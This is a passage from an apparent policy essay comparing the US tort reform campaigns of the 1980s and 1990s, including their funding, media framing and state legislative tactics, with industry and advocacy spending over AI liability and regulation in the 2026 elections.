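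Large corporate donors supplied most of ATRA's funding, according to a *Legal Times* report cited in *Civil Justice Skewed* (Gottlieb and Doroshow, 2026). The paper also cites a 1995 investigation that found nearly 40 insurers and insurance organisations among ATRA's members. Gottlieb and Doroshow work for the Center for Justice & Democracy, which campaigns against tort reform, so the figures they cite need checking. ATRA's account lists both small and large companies as members but doesn't break down their contributions.

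### Tobacco money and the local groups

The best-known figure comes from Gottlieb and Doroshow, who report that the tobacco industry allocated about $5.5 million to ATRA in 1995, when ATRA's budget was $10.2 million. *Big Tobacco's Covert Role in "Tort Reform"*, an older fact sheet from the same organisation, the Center for Justice & Democracy, cites a budget from the cigarette makers' law firm, Covington & Burling, that gives a lower figure of nearly $3 million received by October 1995.

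The larger figure may be the allocation for the whole year and the smaller one the money already spent. Tobacco companies provided 54 percent of ATRA's budget by the larger figure and a little under 30 percent by the smaller. Even the smaller share would make the industry a very large donor, and it wanted to hide its role. In January 1995 Keith Teel, a partner at Covington & Burling, advised the companies that their media campaign "must not be linked to the tobacco industry."

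Some of the money went to local groups, most of them called Citizens Against Lawsuit Abuse. ATRA created these groups with APCO, a public relations firm that had been advising Philip Morris on tort coalitions since 1988. For 1994, the tobacco companies set aside $100,000 for ATRA to spend on the California groups and another $100,000 for ten groups in Texas. In 1992, a Philip Morris vice president told his superiors that the company had helped organise Louisiana's group.

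Lorillard, which covered 10 percent of the tobacco industry's tort reform budget, gave $27,500 to a similar group in Mississippi in 1993. R.J. Reynolds, which covered 35 percent, gave the group more than $100,000. Both payments imply an industry total of about $280,000, and this agreement makes the figures more believable.

These documents are good evidence for the critics' claim that companies helped build groups that looked like grassroots campaigns. They don't show that the local members were insincere. A Texas shopkeeper who joined after an expensive lawsuit had a real complaint, regardless of who paid for the group's office.

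Most of the tobacco payments in these documents come from 1992 or later, but the main wave of tort reform ran from about 1985 to 1988. The towns and doctors who complained in 1986 were not members of groups that tobacco companies funded in 1994. The documents therefore support the campaign view better for the 1990s than for the original reversal.

### The Chamber of Commerce and the later coalition

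In 1998 the US Chamber of Commerce, the largest US business lobby, created the Institute for Legal Reform to work on tort reform. The institute spent $490.9 million on federal lobbying from 1999 to 2020, or about $22 million a year, according to Gottlieb and Doroshow. The Chamber then absorbed it. These figures come from reports that lobbying groups must file themselves, so opponents have little room to inflate them. They exclude state lobbying, although state legislatures passed most tort reforms.

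ATRA's tax filing shows revenue of about $5.5 million in 2024, roughly half its 1995 budget even before adjusting for inflation. It gave more than $1.6 million of that to a new national version of Citizens Against Lawsuit Abuse. The Civil Justice Reform Group collects money from large companies and distributes it to organisations like ATRA. Its board consists entirely of corporate lawyers and senior employees, and it gave ATRA $24.2 million between 2007 and 2024. The insurer Chubb disclosed paying $950,000 to the Chamber's institute and $200,000 to ATRA in 2024.

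The American Legislative Exchange Council connected the coalition to state legislators. Lawmakers pay $100 a year to belong, companies pay thousands, and together they write model bills. Victor Schwartz, the Schwartz of Schwartz and Silverman, led the council's civil justice task force while serving as ATRA's general counsel.

The coalition's ordinary members did not always care much about lawsuits. The National Federation of Independent Business lobbies for tort reform on behalf of small firms, but Gottlieb and Doroshow say its members have repeatedly ranked the subject near the bottom of their concerns. Doctors' interest depended on the cost of insurance. The American Medical Association ran a large campaign between 2002 and 2005, when premiums were high. In a 2020 interview about doctors' legal challenges, its top litigator did not mention juries or insurance rates.

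Gottlieb and Doroshow blame insurers for these cycles, but the pattern fits the correction view just as well, since doctors would complain about rising premiums whether insurers were overcharging them or claims against them had increased. On either account, a jump in premiums brings doctors into the coalition.

### Trial lawyers, consumer groups and lawyers in office

Trial lawyers did the most to defend the tort system, alongside consumer groups such as Public Citizen and, from 1998, the Center for Justice & Democracy. Lawyers could afford a long fight. The tort system handled about $265 billion in 2010, and fees took around 30 percent or more of that, according to estimates cited in *The Role of Lawyer-Legislators in Shaping the Law* (Matter and Stutzer 2015). Trial lawyers' associations gave generously to Democratic candidates, which some scholars think partly explains why the party opposed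 tort reform.

Legislators who had worked as lawyers were also less likely than other legislators to vote for bills restricting lawsuits, by 7.3 percentage points in Congress and 6.9 points in the states. Matter and Stutzer found this by studying 64 votes on tort bills in Congress and 17 state legislatures between 1995 and 2014, adjusting for party and other characteristics.

Matter and Stutzer conclude that lawyers in legislatures were at least partly protecting their own incomes when they voted on tort law. They found no gap between lawyers and other legislators in a random sample of votes on other subjects, which suggests that the lawyers didn't simply have different politics. Members of Congress with law degrees who had never practised didn't oppose tort reform more than anyone else. In the states, lawyers who couldn't run again because of term limits were especially likely to support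 bills that expanded liability, so they weren't just trying to please voters. The votes can't rule out that practising law also changed what they believed about lawsuits.

The effect on outcomes was modest. About a third of the House of Representatives had worked as lawyers, so a 7.3-point gap would change about 11 of 435 votes. In a state chamber of 100 members, it would usually change one or two. Party mattered far more, with Republicans in Congress about 85 points more likely than Democrats to support the bills.

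*The Role of Party Politics in Medical Malpractice Tort Reforms* (Matter and Stutzer, 2015) separates the effect of party from that of voters' views by comparing states where one party only narrowly controlled the legislature, since voters in those states should be fairly similar. States with a narrow Republican majority in the lower house were 50 to 150 percent more likely to pass a malpractice reform in any given year than those with a narrow Democratic majority. For example, if the chance under Democrats was 4 percent, it would be 6 to 10 percent under Republicans.

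*The Decline of the Lawyer Politician* found that lawyers in the House were more likely than other members to oppose tort reform. It also found that lawyers' share of Congress fell from almost 80 percent in the mid-nineteenth century to under 40 percent by 2016. AI companies that ask for limits on lawsuits will therefore meet a little less resistance from lawyers in Congress.

### The AI line-up

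On AI, the companies most likely to face lawsuits are divided, and some of them pay for the defence of AI rules.

Technology trade groups most closely resemble the old tort reform coalition. NetChoice, whose members include Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and TechNet both defend Section 230, the federal law that protects online platforms from suits over what their users post. TechNet also lobbies for federal law to override state rules. The Computer and Communications Industry Association has opposed bills that would preserve state remedies for parents. These groups spend little on federal lobbying compared with their members. Public Citizen, which favours more regulation, counted $314 million in lobbying by technology companies in the first three quarters of 2025.

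Opponents of AI rules also have some direct overlap with the tort reform coalition. A lawyer for OpenAI has served on the board of the Product Liability Advisory Council, which files briefs for manufacturers in major injury cases. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce already has the lobbyists, money and experience with liability law that a campaign against AI lawsuits would need.

The largest election network on this side is Leading the Future. Its main organisation is a super PAC, a committee that can raise and spend unlimited money on elections but can't give it to candidates. The network launched in August 2025 and wants light regulation under a single national law. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who run the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each, according to Stan's *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026). OpenAI's president,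 Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among its biggest donors. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026) also lists the investors Joe Lonsdale and Ron Conway and the AI company Perplexity as donors.

Totals for the network vary. It announced that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million by April, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Two months later, OpenSecrets, which tracks campaign money, found more than $75 million in federal filings, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). The higher figure includes the affiliates, so it isn't necessarily an exaggeration. The Intercept found that Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations. A watchdog group alleges that this breaks disclosure rules, according to Bot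 Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Even so, Leading the Future's main donors are much better known than the tobacco companies behind ATRA were in 1995.

Public First, the rival network, wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave $20 million to its nonprofit arm, Public First Action, on the condition that the money not go to elections. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million to the network. The nonprofit doesn't disclose its donors, but its head, Brad Carson, told CNBC that they include employees of OpenAI and Google. By July, AI industry donors had given $75.1 million to Leading the Future and about $23 million to Public First's two party-based super PACs, according to figures from Citation Needed, a newsletter that tracks technology money in politics.

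The two networks differ less on policy than this rivalry suggests. Leading the Future supports the final, weaker form of New York's RAISE Act, but spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, the state legislator who had pushed for the stricter version. Public First opposes overriding state laws without replacing them, but Carson told CNBC that if Congress passed a comprehensive federal law, preemption would be "a natural part of our constitutional order." OpenAI has backed a proposed liability shield in Illinois. Few of the companies oppose every rule, and they mostly disagree about how strict a national law should be and what it should replace.

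Public First's money partly addresses the worry that nobody earns a fee by defending disclosure laws. But the money depends heavily on one company, Anthropic, which could also be sued. Anthropic has reasons to defend laws like SB 53, but those reasons don't apply to jury awards, and a damages cap would reduce what it might have to pay. If legislatures tried to cap awards in AI cases, the injured families would probably have to rely on trial lawyers, as earlier plaintiffs did.

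Parents such as Megan Garcia have little money, but they make it harder to describe AI lawsuits as a game played by lawyers. They are as sympathetic as the doctors and towns that supported tort reform in 1986, but they want companies held liable. State attorneys general bring public money and legal staff, though opponents can campaign against them. In 2022 the Alliance for Consumers, a group that attacks attorneys general over consumer lawsuits, advertised against Iowa's Democratic attorney general, Tom Miller, who then lost. Iowa is now one of the states suing OpenAI under his Republican successor, so replacing an attorney general doesn't necessarily protect an AI company.

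### Alex Bores and the 2026 primaries

The two networks spent $50.7 million on congressional primaries in 2026, including $21.3 million for or against Bores in a single Manhattan district (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*). Other totals are higher because they include more groups. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, counts about $19 million for Bores and $8 million against him from all AI-related super PACs.

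Bores narrowly lost the June primary to Micah Lasher, who got 39 percent of the vote. The result is hard to credit to Leading the Future, because Lasher was the favourite and had $10 million in support from Michael Bloomberg, and Bores had far more AI money behind him than against him. Lasher then promised to pursue the same AI agenda. Bores said the race had shown that an issue once seen as minor was at the forefront of politics, according to the Arizona Capitol Times (2026).

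Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that both networks were also sending a signal to politicians other than Bores. A legislator thinking of sponsoring an AI bill now knows that it could bring $8 million of attack ads, but also help from Public First.

Results elsewhere were mixed. In Texas, the Republican arm of Leading the Future spent about $372,000 on an ad for Chris Gober that barely mentioned AI, and he won his nomination, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Fortune (2026) reported in March that the AI and cryptocurrency industries "spent big and lost often" in Illinois. In Utah, Republican Doug Fiefia won his June state Senate race after resisting White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026).

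By July, 25 of the 28 candidates that Leading the Future supported had won their primaries, and only one had lost. Public First had backed candidates in 11 races, and only Bores had lost. AI groups usually support incumbents, who nearly always win, so these records are less impressive than they look.

### The November losses

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats over the election cycle. The $250 million figure often given in headlines includes about $170 million from the cryptocurrency industry, according to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026). Elon Musk, who owns an AI company, gave more than $445 million to Republican causes, according to *Elon Musk Wasted Nearly Half a Billion Dollars on Major Midterm Defeats* (Mesa, 2026). His donations were separate from both AI networks.

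After the primaries, the AI groups avoided close contests. In late October, Sledge found that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to competitive general election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats. The results below come from *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) and cover the competitive races with AI money that had a result by 4 November. Some of that money was spent during the primaries.

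| Race | AI money | Crypto money | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Nearly $4.1 million for Darline Graham | None listed | Graham lost |
| Michigan Senate | Just over $1 million for Mike Rogers | $810,000 for Rogers | Rogers lost |
| Alabama 2nd District | $960,000 for Rhett Marques, from Public First | Over $200,000 for Marques and against his opponent | Marques lost |
| Maine Senate | $810,000 for Susan Collins | None listed | Collins lost |
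| Iowa Senate | $171,000 for Ashley Hinson | $700,000 on the same side | Hinson lost |
| Kansas Senate | $81,000 for Roger Marshall | None listed | Marshall lost |
| North Carolina 1st District | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout, from Leading the Future; $612,000 against her, from a group that wants stricter rules | None listed | Buckhout lost |
| Colorado 8th District | $600,000 against Gabe Evans, from Public First; $977,000 for Manny Rutinel from an AI-focused group | The AI-focused group's funder is a crypto billionaire | Rutinel beat Evans |
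| Nebraska Senate | $263,000 for Pete Ricketts, from Public First | About $13.9 million for Ricketts or against his opponent | Ricketts won |

White counts nine competitive races in which the crypto and AI side spent a total of $74.7 million on losing candidates. AI groups spent about $7.1 million of that, less than a tenth, across six of the races. Most of the rest was crypto money in one Ohio race. The AI industry lost the November race it spent the most on, but it hadn't spent very much.

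The losses are also weak evidence of what voters think of AI money, because Democrats won both chambers of Congress and most of the losing candidates were Republicans who might have lost anyway. Public First spent $960,000 on one of them. The South Carolina race is better evidence, because the Democrat, Annie Andrews, made an issue of AI and called her opponent "Data Center Darline." Stan puts spending there by groups linked to Leading the Future at $4.8 million, somewhat more than White does.

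Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts." Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Candidates backed by Leading the Future did win in the primaries and in safe seats, but White warns against judging super PACs by such wins. Fairshake, the crypto network that served as a model for the AI super PACs, won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

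AI companies could still succeed in Congress despite a poor election. After Fairshake spent heavily in 2024, Congress passed a major law on stablecoins, digital currencies tied to assets like the dollar, partly because lawmakers feared crypto companies. Lawmakers had less reason to fear AI companies after the 2026 election, but Leading the Future still had just over $20 million left.

### Whether hospitals, schools and small businesses would join

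Leading the Future's known donors are mostly investors and technology executives. To build a coalition like ATRA's, the AI industry would need members in every district. The obvious candidates are the hospitals, schools and small firms that deploy AI systems.

Doctors, hospitals and ordinary businesses have little reason to fight frontier safety laws like SB 53, which mainly bind the largest developers. They have more reason to worry about liability. A hospital could be sued when an AI system misreads a scan, and a business could find that its insurer has excluded an AI-related claim. Doctors have joined campaigns against liability when their premiums rose, and they might do so again if malpractice insurers charged more for AI or refused to cover it. Insurers haven't done either on any large scale. Most malpractice premiums didn't rise in 2025, according to research by the American Medical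 Association.

Deployers and developers also have conflicting interests in a lawsuit. A hospital will say that the developer sold it a faulty system, and the developer will say that a doctor should have checked the result. A law that protected only developers could leave the hospital paying more of the damages, especially in a state that still has joint and several liability, so hospitals would have good reason to oppose it. They would be more likely to support caps on damages, which limit what every defendant pays.

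Schools could end up supporting or opposing AI accountability rules. A school that gives pupils an AI tutor may worry that parents will sue it, but it may also want to recover its own costs from the developer. Opponents of the rules might find it easier to recruit small businesses, or at least to speak for them. The National Federation of Independent Business lobbied for tort reform even though its members cared more about other issues, so opponents might need only a few organisations with small-business members.

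Transport companies are the most likely to link the two movements. Waymo, Uber, FedEx and General Motors belong to the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association, which lobbies on liability for self-driving vehicles. Trucking companies and Uber are already funding ordinary tort reform. By April 2026, Uber had given $8.3 million to a New York group that successfully campaigned to limit what people injured in crashes can recover. In Texas, tort reformers and trucking and fuel associations founded a coalition in 2025 that already has more than 600 members, including insurers, local chambers of commerce and energy companies. These groups could win laws that also protect AI companies in court without mentioning AI.

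## How lawsuits and AI rules are described to the public, and whether it matters

Tort reformers told the public that greedy lawyers were taking doctors, school sports and playgrounds away from ordinary people. They seldom sought sympathy for insurers or drug companies in their advertisements. Opponents of AI rules haven't yet found a story that works as well.

### "We all pay the price"

In 1986 the Insurance Information Institute, a trade group, launched a $6.5 million advertising campaign about what it called the "lawsuit crisis." It expected to reach 90 percent of American adults through network television, newspapers and magazines. Daniels and Martin describe three of the print ads. The first, "The Lawsuit Crisis is Bad for Babies," showed a newborn in its mother's arms and warned that obstetricians were giving up deliveries. The second showed a forlorn high school football player whose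 sport might disappear, and the third showed a clergyman afraid to counsel his congregation.

The campaign's slogan was "We all pay the price." It recast a dispute over whether a company or an injured person should bear a loss as one over whether the public should pay for other people's lawsuits.

Aetna, a large insurer, followed in 1987 with eight ads in national publications. In "Sue City, USA", it blamed lawsuits for closing parks and playgrounds. In "55 cents on the dollar", it said that victims typically received only 55 cents of each dollar spent on a personal injury suit. This argument was more serious than most because it concerned the cost of the whole system and applied equally to honest and silly claims.

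*The Impact That It Has Had Is between People's Ears* (Daniels and Martin, 2000) shows that Aetna built these ads on a poll it commissioned from Louis Harris and Associates in 1986. The poll's results were more mixed than the ads. Although 77 percent of respondents wanted some change to the system, more wanted minor change (43 percent) than major change (34 percent). Harris also asked about possible reasons for "the rise in the overall cost of lawsuits", a wording that assumed costs had risen. Excessive jury awards were a major reason according to 56 percent of respondents, but 60 percent said the same of insurers that failed to settle fairly and promptly, an answer Aetna did not build an ad around.

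ATRA took up the theme in 1990 with posters headed "Lawsuit Abuse! Guess Who Picks Up the Tab." One showed a pregnant woman who couldn't find maternity care. In 1992 more than 20,000 of the posters began to appear on New York's subway trains and buses and in its stations. Since 2002 ATRA has published a yearly report, "Judicial Hellholes", which names the courts it considers most unfair to defendants. ATRA chooses the courts itself, so the list is better evidence of what businesses dislike than of how courts compare.

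Frank Luntz, a Republican pollster, told party activists in a 1997 guidebook that the civil justice system came with "a ready-made villain: the lawyer." By then, tort reformers were also portraying someone as the victim, usually the local doctor or the doctor's patients.

### The McDonald's coffee case

In 1992 Stella Liebeck, who was about 80, spilled a cup of McDonald's coffee on her lap in the passenger seat of a parked car. She suffered third-degree burns on her legs, groin and buttocks. According to the Center for Justice & Democracy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, she spent eight days in hospital, needed skin grafts, and offered to settle for $20,000, which McDonald's refused. The group says the third-degree burns covered 16 percent of her body, but the University of Washington's *Trial lawyers and lawsuits* (2004) gives 6 percent, so the higher figure may include milder burns.

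At the trial in 1994, the jury learned that McDonald's served its coffee at 180 to 190 degrees Fahrenheit and had ignored some 700 earlier complaints. It set Liebeck's compensation at $200,000, reduced that by 20 percent because it found her partly at fault, and added $2.7 million in punitive damages. One juror, Betty Farnham, thought the suit was frivolous when the trial began but ended up arguing for a total of $9.6 million, according to an Occidental College course handout.

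Judge Robert Scott found the punitive damages excessive. He cut them to $480,000, three times the compensation, as the Los Angeles Times' *Judge Cuts Award in Scalding-Coffee Suit to $640,000* reported. This reduced Liebeck's total award from about $2.9 million to $640,000, and the two sides later settled.

Haltom and McCann studied the newspaper coverage and found that almost every story left out important evidence. Most accounts did not mention the earlier complaints, the severity of the burns or the testimony on how quickly hot liquid destroys skin. Many did not report the judge's reduction of the damages. Most implied that Liebeck had been driving. The *Wall Street Journal* published an investigation that reported some of the evidence the jurors had heard, but other outlets kept repeating the early errors.

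A reader who knew all the facts could still think $2.7 million was too much, as the judge did, but few readers had the facts. Aetna's first ad in 1987, five years before Liebeck's accident, opened with a woman who spilled hot coffee on her lap in a car and sued the restaurant. The story of Liebeck's case may have spread so easily because reformers had already taught people how to interpret such a case.

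### What the news reported

Haltom and McCann also examined 2,347 stories about lawsuits published in five national newspapers in the 1980s and 1990s. The stories reported more than three times as many wins for plaintiffs as for defendants, although plaintiffs win fewer than half of tort trials. The number of stories grew roughly sevenfold after the mid-1980s. Over about the same period, product liability and malpractice filings in state courts grew no faster than the population, though the trend varied by state.

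Magazines gave an even stranger picture. *Media Reporting of Jury Verdicts* (MacCoun, 2005) describes an earlier study in which MacCoun and Daniel Bailis compared 249 articles from five news and business magazines with court records.

| Measure | Magazine articles, 1980-1990 | Court records |
|---|---|---|
| Share about car accidents | 2 percent | 60 percent of tort filings |
| Share about product liability | 49 percent | 4 percent of tort filings |
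| Share about medical malpractice | 25 percent | 7 percent of tort filings |
| Plaintiff won at trial | 85 percent | 50 percent in 75 state courts, 1992 |
| Median award | $1.75 million | $51,000 in the same courts |

The gap in awards comes partly from which cases the magazines chose, since product suits involve worse injuries than most car crashes. But the median award in product cases in those state courts was $260,000, so the magazine figure was still nearly seven times as high.

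Haltom and McCann partly blame a skilled public relations campaign by business and insurers. They also blame reporters, who rarely have time to sit through a trial, and the trial lawyers' national groups, which lobbied legislators in private instead of answering the campaign in public.

MacCoun once held a similar view but now thinks politics may have had little to do with the distorted numbers. Jury awards can't go below zero but have almost no upper limit. Journalists look for extreme cases, and only a plaintiff's victory can produce an extreme award, so even a newspaper with no view on tort reform would report too many huge verdicts.

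This convincingly explains the skewed numbers, but not the opinions printed with them. MacCoun and Bailis found that 10 percent of the magazine articles called Americans too litigious and 13 percent mentioned possible harm to the economy, while only one article suggested that the tort system was working properly. The explanation also doesn't account for the sevenfold growth in coverage, since awards had no upper limit in 1980 either. The insurers' campaign could have caused the growth, but so could the insurance crisis.

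MacCoun adds that exaggerated accounts of awards might backfire on the reformers. Someone who thinks lawsuits usually pay millions has more reason to sue and less reason to accept a modest settlement.

### Whether the stories changed verdicts

The psychologist Elizabeth Loftus tested insurers' magazine ads on mock jurors in the 1970s. According to Daniels and Martin, she reported in 1979 that seeing an ad once could "dramatically lower" the amount a juror was willing to award for pain and suffering. If real jurors react the same way, insurers can get some of the benefit of a damages cap without new legislation. But a real juror may have seen the ad months before the trial, and then hears days of evidence and reaches a verdict with other people.

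In a 1998 experiment by Shari Diamond, Michael Saks and Stephan Landsman, the best predictor of whether a juror would find the defendant liable was whether the juror thought plaintiffs in general get too much or too little. Daniels and Martin point out that the experiment didn't test where this belief came from. Jurors might have got it from the ads, the news, or a neighbour who filed a baseless lawsuit.

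*An Empirical Analysis of “Tort Tales”* (2015) reports a survey experiment with 742 Americans in which telling people about the legend of the coffee case increased their support for tort reform. This is good evidence that the story changes opinions, at least in the short run. Support was highest among people who had the facts of the case wrong, but their mistakes may not have caused that support, since people who already dislike lawsuits may be more willing to believe the worst version of the story.

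Daniels and Martin looked for effects outside the laboratory, in Texas. Citizens Against Lawsuit Abuse groups there reached future jurors as well as voters. One of their billboards stood beside a freeway that many jurors took to the Fort Worth courthouse. Daniels and Martin interviewed 96 plaintiffs' lawyers and surveyed many more by post in 1999 and early 2000, receiving 552 usable replies.

About 91 percent of the lawyers said the campaigns had hurt their practices. Some 84 percent thought juries were less likely to side with a plaintiff than five years earlier, and 89 percent thought they were less likely to award noneconomic damages. A defence lawyer called the campaigns his "silent helper."

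According to Daniels and Martin, a change in verdicts affects people who never go to court. Lawyers and insurance adjusters read reports of local verdicts and use them to set the going rate for settlements. When verdicts fall, insurers offer less, and lawyers on contingent fees turn away small cases that no longer cover their costs. Of the lawyers who handled ordinary, lower-value claims, 45 percent said they took fewer car crash cases than five years before. Crash suits filed in Texas fell from 22,234 in 1995 to 19,192 in 1998 while the population grew, so MacCoun's worry about encouraging lawsuits doesn't seem to have come true there.

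These are mostly lawyers' impressions, and only about a fifth of those surveyed sent a usable reply. The mailing list came from the state's trial lawyers' association, whose members had good reason to resent the campaigns. Texas also changed its laws in the same years. Governor George W. Bush declared a legislative emergency over "frivolous lawsuits" in 1995 and then signed a series of tort reforms, according to the Center for Justice & Democracy's *Fact Sheet* on the local groups. Some of the lawyers blamed their own profession's advertising for turning jurors against them. Daniels and Martin say it is unclear whether the campaigns were as successful as the lawyers believed.

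The survey found that while crash cases became harder to win, some of these lawyers moved into suits against nursing homes because juries in those cases were still willing to award substantial sums. The share of the lawyers handling any nursing home cases rose from about 9 percent to 22 percent in five years. If the lawyers were right about juries, the campaigns had made jurors suspicious of drivers with sore necks but not of neglected nursing home patients.

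### Kagan's objection and the insurers' reply

The political scientist Robert Kagan reviewed Haltom and McCann's book in *How Much Do Conservative Tort Tales Matter?* (2006). He objects that such stories may matter less than interests and institutions. *Total Justice and Tort Tales* places Kagan between the tort system's admirers and its detractors, and says he tends to stress the drawbacks of American litigation.

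The history gives his objection considerable support. Insurers were already warning jurors about excessive awards in 1953, and two companies had spent at least $10 million on similar ads by 1979, but courts kept expanding liability. Legislatures turned against that expansion when insurance became scarce, which suggests that the shortage influenced them more than the ads. Some states also passed far more tort reforms than others, a difference that the amount of litigation and the party in power partly explain but national advertising can't. The ads may still have had a smaller effect by giving legislators who wanted to act a popular reason for it.

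Insurers told their critics that the problem was real. In *Enhancing Juror Effectiveness*, Pendell (1989), who supervised Aetna's work on civil justice reform, rejects the charge that insurers invented the reform to hide their own business failures. Pendell says litigation had become more costly and less predictable, which was keeping businesses and governments from providing services at affordable prices. Peter Schuck likewise wrote, in an essay published by the Manhattan Institute, that liability had "dramatically expanded" on almost all fronts.

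Pendell's best evidence on unpredictability comes from a Connecticut judge who recorded the plaintiff's demand and the defendant's offer before each trial. Plaintiffs won 101 cases in his courthouse between 1984 and 1988. In 59 percent of them, the jury awarded more than the demand or less than the offer. That is a striking result, though cases tend to reach trial because the two sides disagree about what they are worth. The figure also includes surprisingly low awards, which were never a complaint in the ads.

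The insurers were right that the costs were real, but their ads were less reliable about the cause. Lawsuits were only part of the reason premiums jumped, and interest rates also contributed.

### How each side describes AI rules

Opponents of AI rules usually say that a "patchwork" of state laws would be hard to follow, that regulation would help China catch up, and that start-ups couldn't afford to comply. The patchwork argument has some merit, because a developer usually offers the same model in every state and may have to build it for the strictest one. The start-up argument is weak against SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which exempt small companies from their main duties. The argument is stronger against liability, because anyone can sue a small developer.

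All three arguments are about harm to companies or to the country. Readers in 1986 could picture their own doctor closing the practice. Few people have lost a service they relied on because of an AI law, so "we all pay the price" has no obvious equivalent yet in the debate over AI rules.

Supporters of AI rules talk about children, jobs and data centres. They have the easier task, because a parent whose child died after months of talking to a chatbot can persuade people without a slogan.

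| | Tort reform | Against AI rules | For AI rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| The problem | A "lawsuit crisis" | A patchwork of laws, and competition from China | Unsafe chatbots, lost jobs, data centres |
| The villain | The greedy lawyer | No clear villain | Large AI companies |
| The victim | The local doctor and the doctor's patients | Start-ups | Children, workers, people living near data centres |

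The 2026 campaign suggests that AI companies were doing worse with the public than their critics were. Sledge reports soaring public outrage over data centres and the threat to jobs. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told him that AI companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout." In *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, Chow (2026) says voter anger over data centres helped Democrats win.

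Neither complaint is really about AI accountability rules, though. SB 53 doesn't protect jobs, and suing over a chatbot's bad advice won't stop a data centre. If a county blocked a data centre its residents hate, they might lose interest in audits and incident reports. Polls on "regulating AI" need the same caution as Aetna's 1986 poll, because someone who says the government should regulate AI might want strict state laws or be just as happy with a single national law that overrides them.

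AI groups changed their tactics during the campaign, most clearly by pulling back from close races, and at least one of their ads barely mentioned AI. Tort reformers, by contrast, wanted as many people as possible to think about lawsuits. An industry that doesn't want voters to think about its product will struggle to run a campaign like the one in 1986.

### The missing villain and victim

No AI campaign seems to have found a villain and a victim to match the greedy lawyer and the local doctor of the tort reform campaigns. Leading the Future campaigned hard against Alex Bores, but a New York legislator is a weak villain for a national audience. Start-up founders are weak victims because most people don't know one and many associate the technology industry with wealth.

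Opponents of the chatbot lawsuits can still blame trial lawyers. R Street already writes of America's "litigation addiction" in arguing against a federal AI liability bill. But the lawyers' clients in these cases are often bereaved parents, and a jury is likely to see them more as Texas juries saw nursing home patients than as they saw drivers with sore necks. Blaming trial lawyers doesn't work against SB 53 or the RAISE Act, because state officials enforce those laws.

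If Kagan is right, the AI industry may not need a story that persuades the public. A company can ask a legislature to delay an audit rule without running ads, and voters who have never heard of the rule won't object.

Insurers' new AI exclusions could still produce a more convincing victim. If a rural clinic dropped an AI tool that its patients liked, because no insurer would cover it, the clinic would resemble the obstetrician of 1986 much more than any start-up founder does.

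## How tort reform passed in the states

In 1975 California's doctors threatened to stop treating patients because malpractice insurance had become hard to get. Legislators who had resisted limits on lawsuits gave in and passed a $250,000 cap on awards for pain and suffering. By 1986 the state's cities and businesses were losing their insurance too, and their lobbyists wanted the same protection, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Deluge of Liability 'Reforms' Seen*.

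### Insurance as a deadline

Sugarman's *Taking Advantage of the Torts Crisis* called the insurance shortage of the 1980s a "window of opportunity" for changing tort law. He argued that legislatures rarely give any issue sustained attention. Tort law is especially easy to neglect because it doesn't divide voters along party lines, so candidates can't expect to win many votes with it. But doctors who were about to lose their insurance couldn't be put off until the next year, as most lobbyists can.

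Supporters of tort reform had only a short time to pass it. By Elliott's count, most of the states that limited joint and several liability or changed the collateral source rule between 1986 and 2003 did so in the first two years. The number of states that restricted punitive damages rose from seven in 1985 to 22 by 1987. That year, premiums for some commercial policies fell by 40 percent, so a state that waited much longer would have voted after the emergency had eased. The Texas legislature meets for only 140 days every second year, so a bill that missed one session had to wait for the next.

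Joseph Sanders and Craig Joyce examined this wave of laws nationwide in "Off to the Races," a 1990 article in the *Houston Law Review*. They spent about 20 pages praising state law reform commissions, according to *The First Fifty Years* (2015), a history of the journal. These commissions study a branch of the law for as long as they need and then draft a bill. Using one would have removed the time pressure that helped the reformers most, so the coalition had little reason to want that.

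The rush also limited what the reformers could ask for. Rabin (1988), in *Some Reflections on the Process of Tort Reform*, compares the 1980s with the years from 1910 to 1921, when 42 states replaced lawsuits over workplace injuries with workers' compensation as part of a much broader political movement to protect workers. Rabin, who had helped draft the American Bar Association's own proposals, thought the 1980s movement "had shallow roots" because it was mainly a protest about insurance. It could therefore win limits on awards but not a new system. This is a good explanation of why the standards of liability mostly survived. Alternatively, businesses may not have wanted a new system, since a no-fault scheme would have paid many injured people who never sue.

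### Bundled bills

Reformers usually put several measures in one bill. In 1987, for example, Texas passed a package that limited punitive damages, changed joint and several liability, and penalized baseless suits. Its main author, John Montford, and a lawyer who helped draft it then described it in law review articles that *The First Fifty Years* calls "celebratory."

A package of reforms holds a coalition together because each member gets something. Engineers care most about joint and several liability, drug companies about punitive damages, and insurers about the whole package. Legislators take only one difficult vote, and reformers can give up a clause or two and still win. Voters are also unlikely to follow a bill that changes six technical rules at once.

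Elliott warns that when a state adopts several reforms as a bundle, researchers struggle to tell which of them changed anything. As a result, it is still hard long afterward to prove that a particular clause failed, and so to build a case for repealing it.

### Starting with sympathetic defendants

After California capped malpractice awards in 1975, other groups could ask why they deserved less protection than doctors. Willie Brown, the Speaker of the state Assembly and a trial lawyer, had opposed the law. He told the Los Angeles Times in 1986 that passing it "absolutely was a mistake" because it had invited these demands. California's legislators introduced more than 300 bills on liability that year. Some would have given immunity to religious organisations, ski lift operators, makers of whooping cough vaccine and private toxic clean-up firms. The state's main tort reform lobby made it a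 priority to extend the doctors' limits to everyone.

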